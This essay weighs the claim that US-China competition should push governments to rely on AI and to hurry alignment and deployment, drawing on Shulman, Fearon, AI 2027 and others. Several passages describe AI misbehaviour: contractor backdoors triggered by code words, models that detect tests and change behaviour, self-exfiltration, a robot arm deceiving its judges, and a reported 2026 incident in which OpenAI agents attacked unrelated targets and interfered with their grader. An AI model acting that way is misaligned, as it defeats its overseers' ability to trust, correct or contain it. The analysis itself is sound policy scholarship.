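# Geopolitical competition as a reason for governments to rely on AI and to hurry its alignment and deployment

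## The argument, its five claims and the terms it needs

Competition between states, above all between the United States and China, is one of the main reasons that officials and writers give for using artificial intelligence (AI) in government and for hurrying its development. Their argument concerns strategic decisions in particular, such as when to raise an alert, where to send a fleet and what to offer in a negotiation. They say that a state that refuses to use capable AI to help with these decisions will lose to a state that does.

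The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, stated the argument in one line in its January AI strategy. In that memorandum Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told senior commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Hegseth grants that some systems will not fully do this, but he wants them in use anyway because he thinks delay is more dangerous. The published text does not quantify either risk.

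Other people start from the same rivalry and end somewhere else. Some want governments to pay for alignment research so that trustworthy systems arrive in time. Some want the United States to build a lead and then spend part of it on caution, and others want an agreement with China that neither side will race. Their disagreements seldom cover the whole argument. Usually they turn on one or two of the five claims that make it up:

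- Usefulness: advanced AI would make some strategic decisions better or faster than officials can.
- Penalty: a state that declines this help loses ground to a rival that accepts it.
- Reliance: states will therefore rely on AI even where they cannot check it.
- Rivalry: a rival is in fact racing.
- Hurry: it is therefore better to speed up alignment, deployment or both than to wait.

### How the claims come apart

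AI's usefulness to governments is narrower than it seems. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), AI could give a decisive advantage in intelligence analysis and operational planning, where people must digest masses of data under time pressure. That advantage lies in speed and volume, and an AI that reads ten thousand intercepts faster than any staff could still judge poorly what a cornered leader will do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung relay the strategist Kenneth Payne's concern that, in the Cuban missile crisis, a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

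Vice President JD Vance described the most severe penalty for falling behind when he worried that a pause might leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the People's Republic of China). Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote him and disagree. The two law professors accept that the countries compete and will continue to. They doubt that falling behind does much lasting harm, because knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods; four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge that can't be downloaded.

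Their evidence covers only part of the penalty, because it concerns how fast a laggard can copy a model. A government that could copy a model in four months but forbade its planners to use it would still go without its help.

Rendall and colleagues split the argument differently. They expect a race to encourage governments to automate even nuclear decisions, which they count among the reasons not to race. So they accept a form of the claim about reliance but reject the claim about hurry. They also doubt the claim about rivalry, at least for now, because China does not obviously talk or behave in public as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

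The claim that governments should hurry is a recommendation, whereas the other four claims describe or predict. Someone who accepts those four must also judge that falling behind a rival would be worse, or more likely, than whatever a badly aligned system might do. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this judgement with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind seemed unacceptable.

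It also matters whether a government hurries alignment or deployment. CNAS calls the urgency of recent US policy appropriate, but expects the decisive advantage to go to whoever can field systems they can rely on. On that view, a state wins by hurrying alignment and may lose the advantage if it hurries deployment ahead of alignment.

### Superintelligence, alignment, the safety tax and loss of control

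Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive task, including strategy. Chess programs have long beaten every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would also have that sort of advantage in diplomacy, logistics and weapons design. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding term for AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

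The argument depends on the kind of AI in question. The Department of War is writing about models that companies already sell. Much of the literature on a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others, is about superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. Experts disagree even about what superintelligence could do. Some fear it could find an enemy's missile submarines and so remove that country's nuclear deterrent, while the political scientist James Fearon, as Rendall and colleagues report, thinks countermeasures would defeat the attempt. A large penalty for falling behind seems plausible with superintelligence, but the penalty may be slight with a model that summarises cables.

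Alignment has to hold when nobody can check it, but that is when it tends to fail. CNAS recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects, with people judging its success through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was grasping the object. Misalignment of this kind differs from ordinary unreliability, which decreases as a system becomes more capable. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, making it more capable will help it find those targets more efficiently.

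American officials do not use the word "alignment" consistently. CNAS points out that Hegseth's memorandum never defines it, and that the Pentagon's lexicon defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in what they do and produce. "Imperfect alignment" could therefore mean anything from a model that moralises at officers to one that conceals its mistakes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, does not use the term. It requires "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment, so the government is telling its officers to accept imperfect alignment while ordering its agencies to assure themselves of something very similar to alignment.

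The safety tax is the speed or capability that a developer or user gives up to make a system safer. The Department of War wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. If a thorough test took 90 days, the tax would be 60 extra days with an older model. Rendall and colleagues write that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. The case for hurrying depends greatly on the size of the tax. If it were close to zero, a state could have both speed and alignment, and there would be little to argue about. A large tax tempts every competitor to skip safety work, which is one reason to want research that makes alignment and testing possible with less loss of speed or capability.

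Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. In self-exfiltration, for example, a model copies itself onto outside computers and runs there, and its operators lose most of their usual means of changing it or shutting it down. CNAS thinks national security agencies may face this problem first, because they are the most likely to run models with the strongest offensive cyber skills.

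Published definitions of loss of control vary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects definitions that refer to failed oversight, to systems operating outside human control, and to systems actively undermining it. The paper argues that enough disruption could make people lose control without any AI gaining it. In Beijing, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It therefore uses the general sense, in which either a thing stops following set rules or human will, or people lose the ability to manage it. Two governments that wanted to promise each other to avoid loss of control would first have to agree on what the term means.

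### Building and adopting, advising and deciding

In a development race, states or companies compete to build the most capable AI first, while in an adoption race, states compete to be first to use AI in government and the armed forces. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was concerned with development in 2024 when it called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The White House was mostly concerned with adoption when it ordered national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment and to bring in the newest models from several suppliers.

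A country can lead in either developing or adopting AI while trailing in the other, since an army may buy or copy a model that its own country's engineers could not have built. Countries may likewise compete to adopt AI without competing to develop it. Rendall and colleagues raise doubts about whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Those doubts are compatible with CNAS's report that the People's Liberation Army has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence infrastructure, because that report is about adoption. An American official who cites the Chinese army's chatbots as proof that Beijing is sprinting towards superintelligence is using evidence of adoption to support a claim about development.

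Two uses of AI inside a government also need to be distinguished, decision support and delegation. Decision support is AI that informs or recommends while an official decides. Delegation means letting an AI system decide, or following its advice without being able to check it. Suppose a system recommends moving a carrier group and presents the satellite images and reasoning behind its advice. An admiral with time to study both and the authority to refuse has decision support. If the same admiral has only four minutes, and the recommendation rests on patterns in more data than a person could read in a year, he is delegating, even if he signs the order. Some delegation is more obvious. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

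An organisation can slide from using AI for decision support to delegating decisions to it without ever choosing to. CNAS says that planning systems usually have no authority to execute decisions, and that analysis systems usually have access to only some of the data. As the systems improve, keeping these limits means giving up more, because a good planning tool is more useful when it is connected to the command network. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, also moves organisations towards delegation. The reliance claim is about delegation, so proof that an army uses AI for decision support, however widely, does not establish it.

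### Why two states might race when neither wants to

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond, even if neither side intends harm. If the United States builds data centres because it fears falling behind, China may take them for preparations to dominate it and build its own, which the United States then sees as confirming its fear. People can therefore make a claim of rivalry true by acting on it. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can create such a dilemma, and Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold.

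Whether the two sides can stop racing depends on what each wants most, and game theorists have two standard models for this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Racing wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids defeat if the rival races. Promises do little to help, since each side has a reason to break its word even when it trusts the other to keep its own. Something has to change the rewards, such as a penalty for cheating that both sides expect to be effective.

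In a trust game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but prefers to race if the other races. Its older name, the stag hunt, comes from a tale of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either could catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who suspects that his partner is about to leave for a hare will go after one himself, and both end up worse off. Reassurance can work in this game because neither side gains by betraying a partner who cooperates.

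States may race in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, so the two can look identical from outside. Beliefs about loss of control help to tell them apart. A government that expects the winner to command a superintelligence may well face a prisoner's dilemma. One that expects a rushed superintelligence to escape whoever builds it has much less to gain by racing against a restrained rival, so its position is closer to a trust game. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control, so even adversaries have a motive to share alignment methods. A self-interested state in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to hurry whatever it believes about its rival, whereas in a trust game it has reason to hurry only if it thinks the rival is likely enough to race, and how likely depends on the payoffs.

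### Which evidence bears on which claim

Evidence on usefulness comes from deployed systems and from experiments that give AI models strategic problems. The best evidence on the penalty is the history of states that came late to a new weapon, although those weapons, unlike AI, did not give advice. Evidence on reliance comes from studies of how people treat a machine's recommendations and from the record of what governments have already let machines decide. Rivalry concerns particular states, so official documents and measured leads count for most and laboratory experiments for very little. Formal models can be used to work out what these four claims would imply for hurry, but not to show that any of them is true. The rest of the case for or against hurry is reasoning about which risk is worse.

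## Why states would rely on AI for strategic decisions

The argument that states will rely on AI for strategy rests mostly on reasoning, because no government has yet had the option of using a superintelligent adviser. It starts from what such an adviser could do for a leader.

### Speed, volume and foresight

Speed matters in a crisis because a good answer loses its value once the rival has moved. Suppose officials need six hours to prepare options for a cabinet, and ministers need another two to choose. An AI that prepares the options in ten minutes cuts the total from eight hours to two hours and ten minutes. The ministers' deliberation then takes up more than nine-tenths of that time, so if the rival speeds up again, the government can save much more time only by shortening it. A government that adopted AI purely for decision support could therefore gain a reason to delegate the decisions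 themselves.

AI would also let a leader attend to more things at once. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose forecasts have influenced how the heads of AI companies picture the future, described this in a two-part 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. A president can't be in every office where his orders might stall, and can't hire enough experts he trusts to go in his place. Shulman expects AI to end that shortage and to show the president which of his agencies is delaying an order.

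Forecasting a rival's intentions might be even more valuable, but it is the hardest of these benefits to establish. Shulman thinks AI could do it better than people, since some people already forecast better than others and AI would apply far more effort to the task. He suggests training a model on data up to 2021, then asking it to predict what happened in 2022 and rewarding it for accuracy. This works well where there are many nearly independent cases, such as the careers of a million workers. World politics has only one history, and its major events are related, so correcting a model's guess about whether there was a recession in 2008 also gives it information about unemployment. A government could therefore have very little evidence that a model can predict wars, even if it has ample evidence that the model can predict the course of ordinary people's lives.

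James Fearon is more doubtful in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He writes that there can be no real test data for the military events leaders most want to predict, so it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts were better than earlier ones or badly misleading. A general could also thwart the AI's prediction by secretly flipping a coin to choose his line of attack.

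Shulman complains that when the evidence supports a probability of 70%, human advisers with an agenda act as though it were 100% or zero. An AI without such an agenda could be wrong quite often and still give better advice. This is a fair point about the usefulness of AI advice, but it doesn't solve Fearon's problem, because a leader would still struggle to find out whether a particular AI had an agenda.

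### What Shulman's advisers would do

Shulman's most detailed example is COVID-19, which he thinks good AI advice would have prevented. He estimates the damage at more than $10 trillion. Experts already knew that coronaviruses were a serious danger, and he thinks it would have been reasonable to spend $100 billion a year to prevent the next pandemic. AI advisers could have made that case in advance to politicians who otherwise saw little reason to listen.

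Once the outbreak began, local officials in Wuhan may have had career reasons to keep bad news from their superiors. An AI in Beijing could still have pieced together hospital reports and news articles and warned the leadership how badly an uncontrolled epidemic would hurt the country and the party. Another AI could have advised the local officials, and those who followed its honest recommendation could have defended themselves by pointing to it if their superiors looked for someone to blame.

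The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its COVID-19 test while preventing others from testing. An AI adviser that the president trusted could have forecast how the delay would affect his chances of re-election and advised him to overrule the agency. Shulman makes a similar point about Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccines before trials had finished. He thinks it should have received at least ten times the money, but politicians feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that failed. If everyone had known that a credible AI recommended the purchase, politicians would instead have feared the embarrassment of refusing it.

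On this account, leaders would listen to AI advice because it serves their own ambitions, and they wouldn't have to wait for a sceptical public to be persuaded. Shulman expects the top leadership in China or the United States to have AIs that their allies built or at least audited. He adds that some leaders without such help might lose power.

The same reasoning makes COVID-19 an awkward model for rivalry between states. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether an opposition party might use its own AI to slow the vaccine down and hurt the incumbent. Shulman answered that most people would find this horrible and that AI would help voters see who was responsible. States have no common electorate to punish sabotage. Every government also wants to defeat a pandemic, whereas in a dispute over territory, excellent advice to one side works against the other. The example therefore supports the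 claim about usefulness much better than the claim about a penalty.

### Why trust has to be earned

Shulman doesn't think leaders should trust an AI just because it performs well. An official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, has good reason to question the answer. A worse possibility is a backdoor, a hidden disposition that affects a model's behavior only after it receives a particular code word. If a military bought its AI from a contractor, the code word might make the system start following the contractor's orders.

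Inspection would not reliably find such a flaw. Shulman compares the problem to searching Windows for weaknesses, which Russian or Chinese security agencies can do without finding every one. Publishing a model's code and training history would help, though people have hidden deliberate flaws in open-source software.

Shulman therefore wants several kinds of checking. Rival factions could each train a model for accuracy and see whether the models' answers agree. Researchers could examine a model's internal workings to find out what it represents as true. They could also order a model to deceive them and see whether their safeguards hold. Shulman cites an experiment of this kind by the AI safety group Redwood Research, which had the language model GPT-4 write code with hidden backdoors and then tested procedures for getting correct code without letting any backdoor through. The procedures had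 some success but were not perfect.

A government might also use a weaker model it trusts to cross-examine a stronger one it doesn't, since following an argument is easier than finding it. This seems most promising where the argument breaks into steps that someone can check. It may help much less in checking a judgement that a foreign president is bluffing.

Trust between rivals is even harder to establish. Ideally, Washington and Beijing would both accept the same model as an honest guide to their negotiations. But a state that is behind in AI has little ability to audit the leader's model, and the leader won't want to hand over the trained model, which gives it much of its bargaining power. Shulman calls these the really hard cases. The two sides would therefore be least likely to have advice they could both believe when one had a large lead, which is also when the other would have the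 most to fear.

### Why refusing might be costly

In the other half of the interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman compares advanced AI to nuclear power, which many countries have restricted or abandoned. Giving up reactors made their electricity somewhat more expensive and their air dirtier, but no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. The major powers did, however, either build nuclear weapons or rely on an ally that had them. Shulman thinks advanced AI would give states some of the same military incentive as nuclear weapons and have a far larger economic effect than reactors.

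This is why he regards military competition as the most powerful obstacle to going slowly. A country can ban reactors by itself, but holding back AI would take an agreement among all the great powers. He thinks such an agreement could bring a significant slowdown if it eased their fear of one another, and he was willing to argue about whether the chance was 10% or 90%.

The penalty Shulman describes comes mainly from an automated economy of robots, factories and AI researchers, which could grow to many times the size of a more cautious rival's. He doubts that a state with such an economy would keep leaving strategy to its ministers, though in principle it could. Even if the law reserved certain decisions for people, he expects a person to "rubber stamp" what the AI advisers propose, much as politicians already sign memos that their staff wrote. A person who signs a proposal without being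 able to check it has delegated the decision to the AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general version of the argument from selection, which is that decision-makers at every level of government and business will come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will be replaced by those who don't. Its detailed argument is about companies. A firm that insisted on strict human oversight would fall behind one that let AI choose its investments and suppliers, and might eventually be unable to compete. Firms that expect AI to take over a task also stop training people for it, which makes the takeover more likely. A foreign ministry might likewise stop training analysts and later have too few to check the AI's work.

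Competition eliminates badly run states less reliably than badly run companies. Badly run firms fail every year and lose their customers to better ones, but states seldom disappear, and they fight too few wars for others to learn much from them. If states come to rely on AI, it will probably be because their leaders copy what seems to work for others or fear what a rival might do with it.

### Twenty contests

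A small advantage could tempt a state to take a large risk. In a hypothetical example, two equal rivals face each other in 20 separate contests, such as naval stand-offs or trade disputes, and each has a 50% chance of winning each contest. One state then adopts an AI adviser that raises its chance to 55%. Each use of the adviser also carries a 1% risk of a disastrous error, such as starting a war that neither side wanted.

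The adopter's expected wins rise from 10 to 11 (20 × 0.55), while its rival's fall to 9. The chance of at least one disaster over the 20 contests is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). If the rival buys an equally good adviser, the advantages cancel and both states return to 10 expected wins, but the risk of disaster remains.

| Who uses the adviser | Expected wins | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
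| Neither state | 10 each | None from this source |
| One state | 11 for the user, 9 for its rival | About 18% |
| Both states | 10 each | About 33% |

Whether the adviser is worth having depends on how bad a disaster would be. Over 20 contests the user gains one extra win and should expect 0.2 disasters, so using the adviser is worthwhile only if one disaster does less harm than five wins do good. That may be true when the worst outcome is a humiliating trade deal, but plainly not when it is a nuclear war. Better testing could change the answer. If it cut the risk of error to 0.1% per contest, the chance of at least one disaster over 20 contests would drop to about 2%.

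The state could learn little of this from its own record. Even with the adviser's help, it would win fewer contests than its rival about a quarter of the time. More than four in five states that used the adviser would get through all 20 contests without a disaster, and their officials could easily take that as proof that the adviser was safe. No government knows the real numbers, which could be better or worse than these.

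### Relying on advice that nobody can check

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about an imaginary American company called OpenBrain, describes how a government might take such a gamble without estimating the odds. By April 2027, people need several days to double-check the research that the company's model, Agent-3, does in one day. Agent-3 makes fewer dishonest statements as its training goes on, but nobody can tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. An older model helps to supervise it. When staff ask Agent-3 about the AI race, it acknowledges theoretical concerns but says that current methods seem to be working.

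By August the President worries about whether the AIs are really on America's side and whether it is safe to connect them to military command networks. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they obey. His officials believe the country will lose catastrophically to China if it stops, so it carries on. In September a new model, Agent-4, becomes too capable for Agent-3 to oversee.

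Even then the government has not put the newest models into its command networks, although older ones have been tested in surveillance and data analysis. It relies on AI indirectly, because the President depends on the company's word and the company depends partly on AI to check other AI. In the story, American diplomats also consider an arms control treaty, but officials fear China and prefer to widen their lead. China is two months behind, has only 10% of the world's computing power and would like to negotiate, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

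The scenario in *AI 2027* has two endings, and the happier one also involves heavy reliance on AI. In that ending, an aligned superintelligence gives a committee of company leaders and officials "extremely good advice", and the United States makes a deal with China's misaligned superintelligence. Such a committee might struggle to tell good advice from an aligned system apart from clever advice from a deceitful one. *AI 2027* aims to predict accurately and makes no recommendations, but a story can only show that its steps fit together, not how likely they are.

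Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if AI never deceived them. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because both needed people's labour and thinking. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Companies that profited from replacing people would have more money to lobby for rules that let them replace more. A state that relied on AI could therefore outcompete its neighbours while its own citizens lost their influence over it. Making each system do what its operators intended would not be enough to prevent this, because the government as a whole might still stop answering to anybody.

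*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled at the level of a capable assistant, governments would still need officials and taxpayers, and much of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would ease.

### Would nuclear weapons limit the penalty?

Fearon's main objection is that the penalty for falling behind in AI is smaller than claimed. He argues that a state with well-protected nuclear weapons would remain dangerous to invade even if its enemy had superintelligence. His example is North Korea, whose population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power defended it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States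 has been unable to coerce it into giving them up despite an enormous lead in wealth and warheads.

To undermine nuclear deterrence, AI would have to either help an attacker destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons before it could fire any, or provide a nearly perfect defence against those that remained. Disarming a well-prepared country would mean finding and hitting its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, against an opponent free to add decoys. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success. A country whose missiles no longer got through could still smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities or send them into harbours on uncrewed submarines.

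He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail even if it is weaker. A state that lagged in AI would be weaker in a fight, but it could still compete by accepting more risk.

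If Fearon is right, a nuclear power in the example of the 20 contests would do better without the adviser, because losing a few more contests would not destroy it but a disastrous error by the adviser might. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though, and losing more contests could still harm them severely. Fearon also accepts that AI might help an army take less vital territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan.

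Fearon makes one further exception, for an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's commanders and leaders. He isn't sure what could be done about that, though he considers it a remote possibility. But an AI adviser that leaders consult every day and no longer check would already have much of the access such an attack requires, so relying on AI could weaken the protection that, on Fearon's argument, makes reliance unnecessary.

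Leaders may also rely on AI to avoid a penalty that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. A president who wrongly thought a rival's AI could disarm his country might hand more decisions to his own AI.

### Rulers and bureaucracies that hold back

Rulers have personal reasons to avoid relying on AI. People who have spent decades acquiring power don't usually hand it over to an adviser, however capable. If AI ran the police and the army, whoever controlled the AI could remove the ruler, and a hidden backdoor might give that control to a supplier or a general. Shulman proposes building systems that refuse illegal orders, including orders to carry out a coup, and that resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, but some rulers would see these restrictions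 as a drawback.

Other states might welcome AI but ruin its advice. Shulman worries about an authoritarian party that scores its members for loyalty and then uses AI to raise the scores. The system would train the party's future leaders to believe the official line. Such a state would rely heavily on AI and might judge the world less accurately as a result, so reliance can spread even where AI doesn't improve decisions.

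None of this guarantees much restraint. A ruler who fears AI at home may fear foreign rivals more, and he can keep AI out of the army while still asking it what to do. He would keep formal authority, but the AI would increasingly make the decisions.

Institutions are also slow to change. Fearon imagines an AI with brilliant ideas about drone swarms. People would still have to build factories and settle thousands of small questions about production and training, on which different parts of the armed forces disagree. Any disadvantage from falling behind may therefore emerge gradually, giving a state time to copy its rivals. Wiblin suggests that in companies the delay could end abruptly, because once AI can manage better than people, a firm can let it plan its own adoption. Shulman agrees that this is very important, but a legislature or a constitutional court is much harder to replace than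 a chief executive.

Slow institutions delay new weapons more than they delay the use of AI advice, since a new missile needs a factory but a president can start taking an AI's advice as soon as he receives it. A government may therefore come to depend on AI for its strategy years before it can carry out the AI's more ambitious recommendations.

### Advice against racing

A good AI adviser might tell a leader not to race. Shulman's preferred outcome was an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time when AI can automate AI research. His second choice was a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two, and his last was a close race between companies. In 2024 he opposed a voluntary pause by the more cautious developers because it would have shifted influence to those who carried on, but he said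 he might view a binding agreement among the great powers differently. An AI that shared these views would advise a president to protect the country's lead and negotiate a deal.

*Introducing Plan A* presents a later scenario in which a president does roughly that. Analysts warn him that if the United States slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage. The warning is true in this story and he accepts it, but he responds by proposing that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees to a treaty.

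Honest advice would sometimes favour racing over restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, an adviser loyal to one state should recommend racing unless it can design a deal that both sides could enforce. In a trust game, it could help by finding out whether the rival would also hold back, but the rival would have to allow close examination before anyone believed the answer.

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same collection, argues that the most dangerous period may be the uncertain one before AGI arrives, and that AGI itself could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. That gives governments a reason to reach AGI sooner. But they will have to decide whether to race before they have AGI to advise them, relying on human judgement and whatever weaker models they have by then. Shulman himself asks how advanced these systems will be when leaders first need their help.

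## What the pressure is said to imply for alignment and deployment

For now, leaders must rely on people for advice about how fast to proceed. Those people disagree mostly about how much time alignment needs, whether money or AI labour could replace some of that time, and whether a rival would use the delay to catch up.

### Hurrying alignment research

The case for hurrying alignment rests on the fewest assumptions. If governments will rely on AI whether or not it is ready, then the sooner trustworthy systems arrive, the less time governments will spend relying on untrustworthy ones. This holds whether or not China is racing, and it applies to a model that plans supply convoys as well as to a superintelligence. In *Politico* in 2023, Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. CNAS expects the advantage to go to whoever fields reliable systems, which gives armed forces a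 selfish reason to want such a project.

One country's research could also make its rivals safer. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They expect that if one state solved alignment and published the solution, others would probably adopt it. The comparison is imperfect because alignment, unlike these links, also makes the technology more powerful in its owner's hands, including those of a government that wants AI for repression or conquest.

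It is much less clear that alignment research can go faster. More money would pay for more researchers and computing time, but a lack of these may not be what is holding the work back. Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung have argued against comparing alignment to the Manhattan Project. One difference is that the physicists could set off a bomb and see whether it worked. A model that behaves well in a test may be aligned, or it may be behaving well because it detected the test. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Paying for ten times as many tests of that kind wouldn't show whether a model is aligned.

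The other hope is that AI could do much of the alignment work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose alignment would take people ten years, and AI could do four-fifths of the work 20 times faster. The AI's share would take about five months instead of eight years. People would still need two years for the rest, such as judging results and waiting for long experiments, so the whole project would take about two years and five months. Doubling the AI's speed would save only about ten more weeks. The same AI would also speed up capabilities research. If that work shrank from ten years to one, alignment would arrive too late despite being four times faster. AI labour therefore helps only if it speeds up safety work at least as much as everything else. The researchers would also be relying on AI whose honesty they were still trying to establish.

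Time for alignment research may be the hardest thing to replace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks the work needs many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research.

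Amodei and Lifland may partly be applying different standards. An extra two years could cut a risk from 20% to 10%, which Amodei could fairly call a great reduction and Lifland would still find intolerable. Neither offers a measurement of how quickly alignment is improving, so both are relying on judgement.

The main worry about hurrying is that partial success might do harm. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AGI would make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as though deterrence could never fail. A supporter of faster research can reply that governments are going to rely on AI anyway, so worse alignment wouldn't make them more careful. This reply is convincing only if that prediction is right. If officials are holding back because they distrust the systems, a reassuring but mistaken result could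 persuade them to delegate.

### Getting there early

Sarah Kreps makes the most direct argument for speed in her chapter "Racing toward clarity". She argues that if the uncertain years before AGI are the most dangerous, it would be safer to get through them quickly. While states can only guess at each other's progress, each may fear that another is about to pull ahead.

A race might shorten the dangerous period but make each year of it more dangerous. If an unhurried approach took five years with a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk would be about 5%. A race that took two years with a 3% annual risk would have a total risk of about 6%. Nobody knows the real figures, and if the race's annual risk were 2%, its total risk would be about 4%, lower than that of the unhurried approach.

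The uncertainty also might not end when AGI arrives. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was stronger, and both go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues accept part of Kreps's case, since AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions that distort human decisions. But those benefits depend on both sides trusting the AI, which a race would make harder.

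In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead in developing superintelligence, which he expected to give a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. In his view, a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to do extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

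His argument is about developing AI quickly, and it doesn't imply that a ministry should hand decisions to the models it can buy today. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* goes further and says that democracies must lead in deployment as well as development, because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI.

Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but they argue that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in America too. He seemed to assume that China would not start a war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and that its government would then either accept American terms or be overthrown at a tolerable cost. He also assumed that Washington would use its lead for safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares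 whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

A country without a lead has no room to slow down, as an advocate of the plan could point out. But the plan also needs a government willing to use its lead this way, and a president who had spent years telling voters that losing the race would be a catastrophe might find it difficult to announce a deliberate slowdown.

The research organisation Forethought argued more modestly in 2025 that steady adoption of AI by governments now is safer than a scramble later. A foreign ministry that begins by having a model summarise cables can find out where the model fails while mistakes do little harm. It has time to train staff, write contracts that let it audit its suppliers, and decide which tasks to keep for people. A ministry that waits until a crisis may have to do all this in a few weeks, and it will probably skip some of it.

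This seems to be the best reason for adopting AI early, but it doesn't support putting the newest model into service before anyone has learned from the last one. Early adoption also carries a risk, because people who have used a model safely for cables may trust it too readily with a crisis. Forethought's argument works best if the ministry decides in advance what evidence it would want before letting AI do more.

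### What imperfect alignment already costs

Incidents in 2026 have made it harder to treat misalignment as only a future problem. In the most serious one, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes the agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to interfere with the system grading their performance.

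Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a forecast, and Amodei runs a competitor of the company where the failure happened, though he adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

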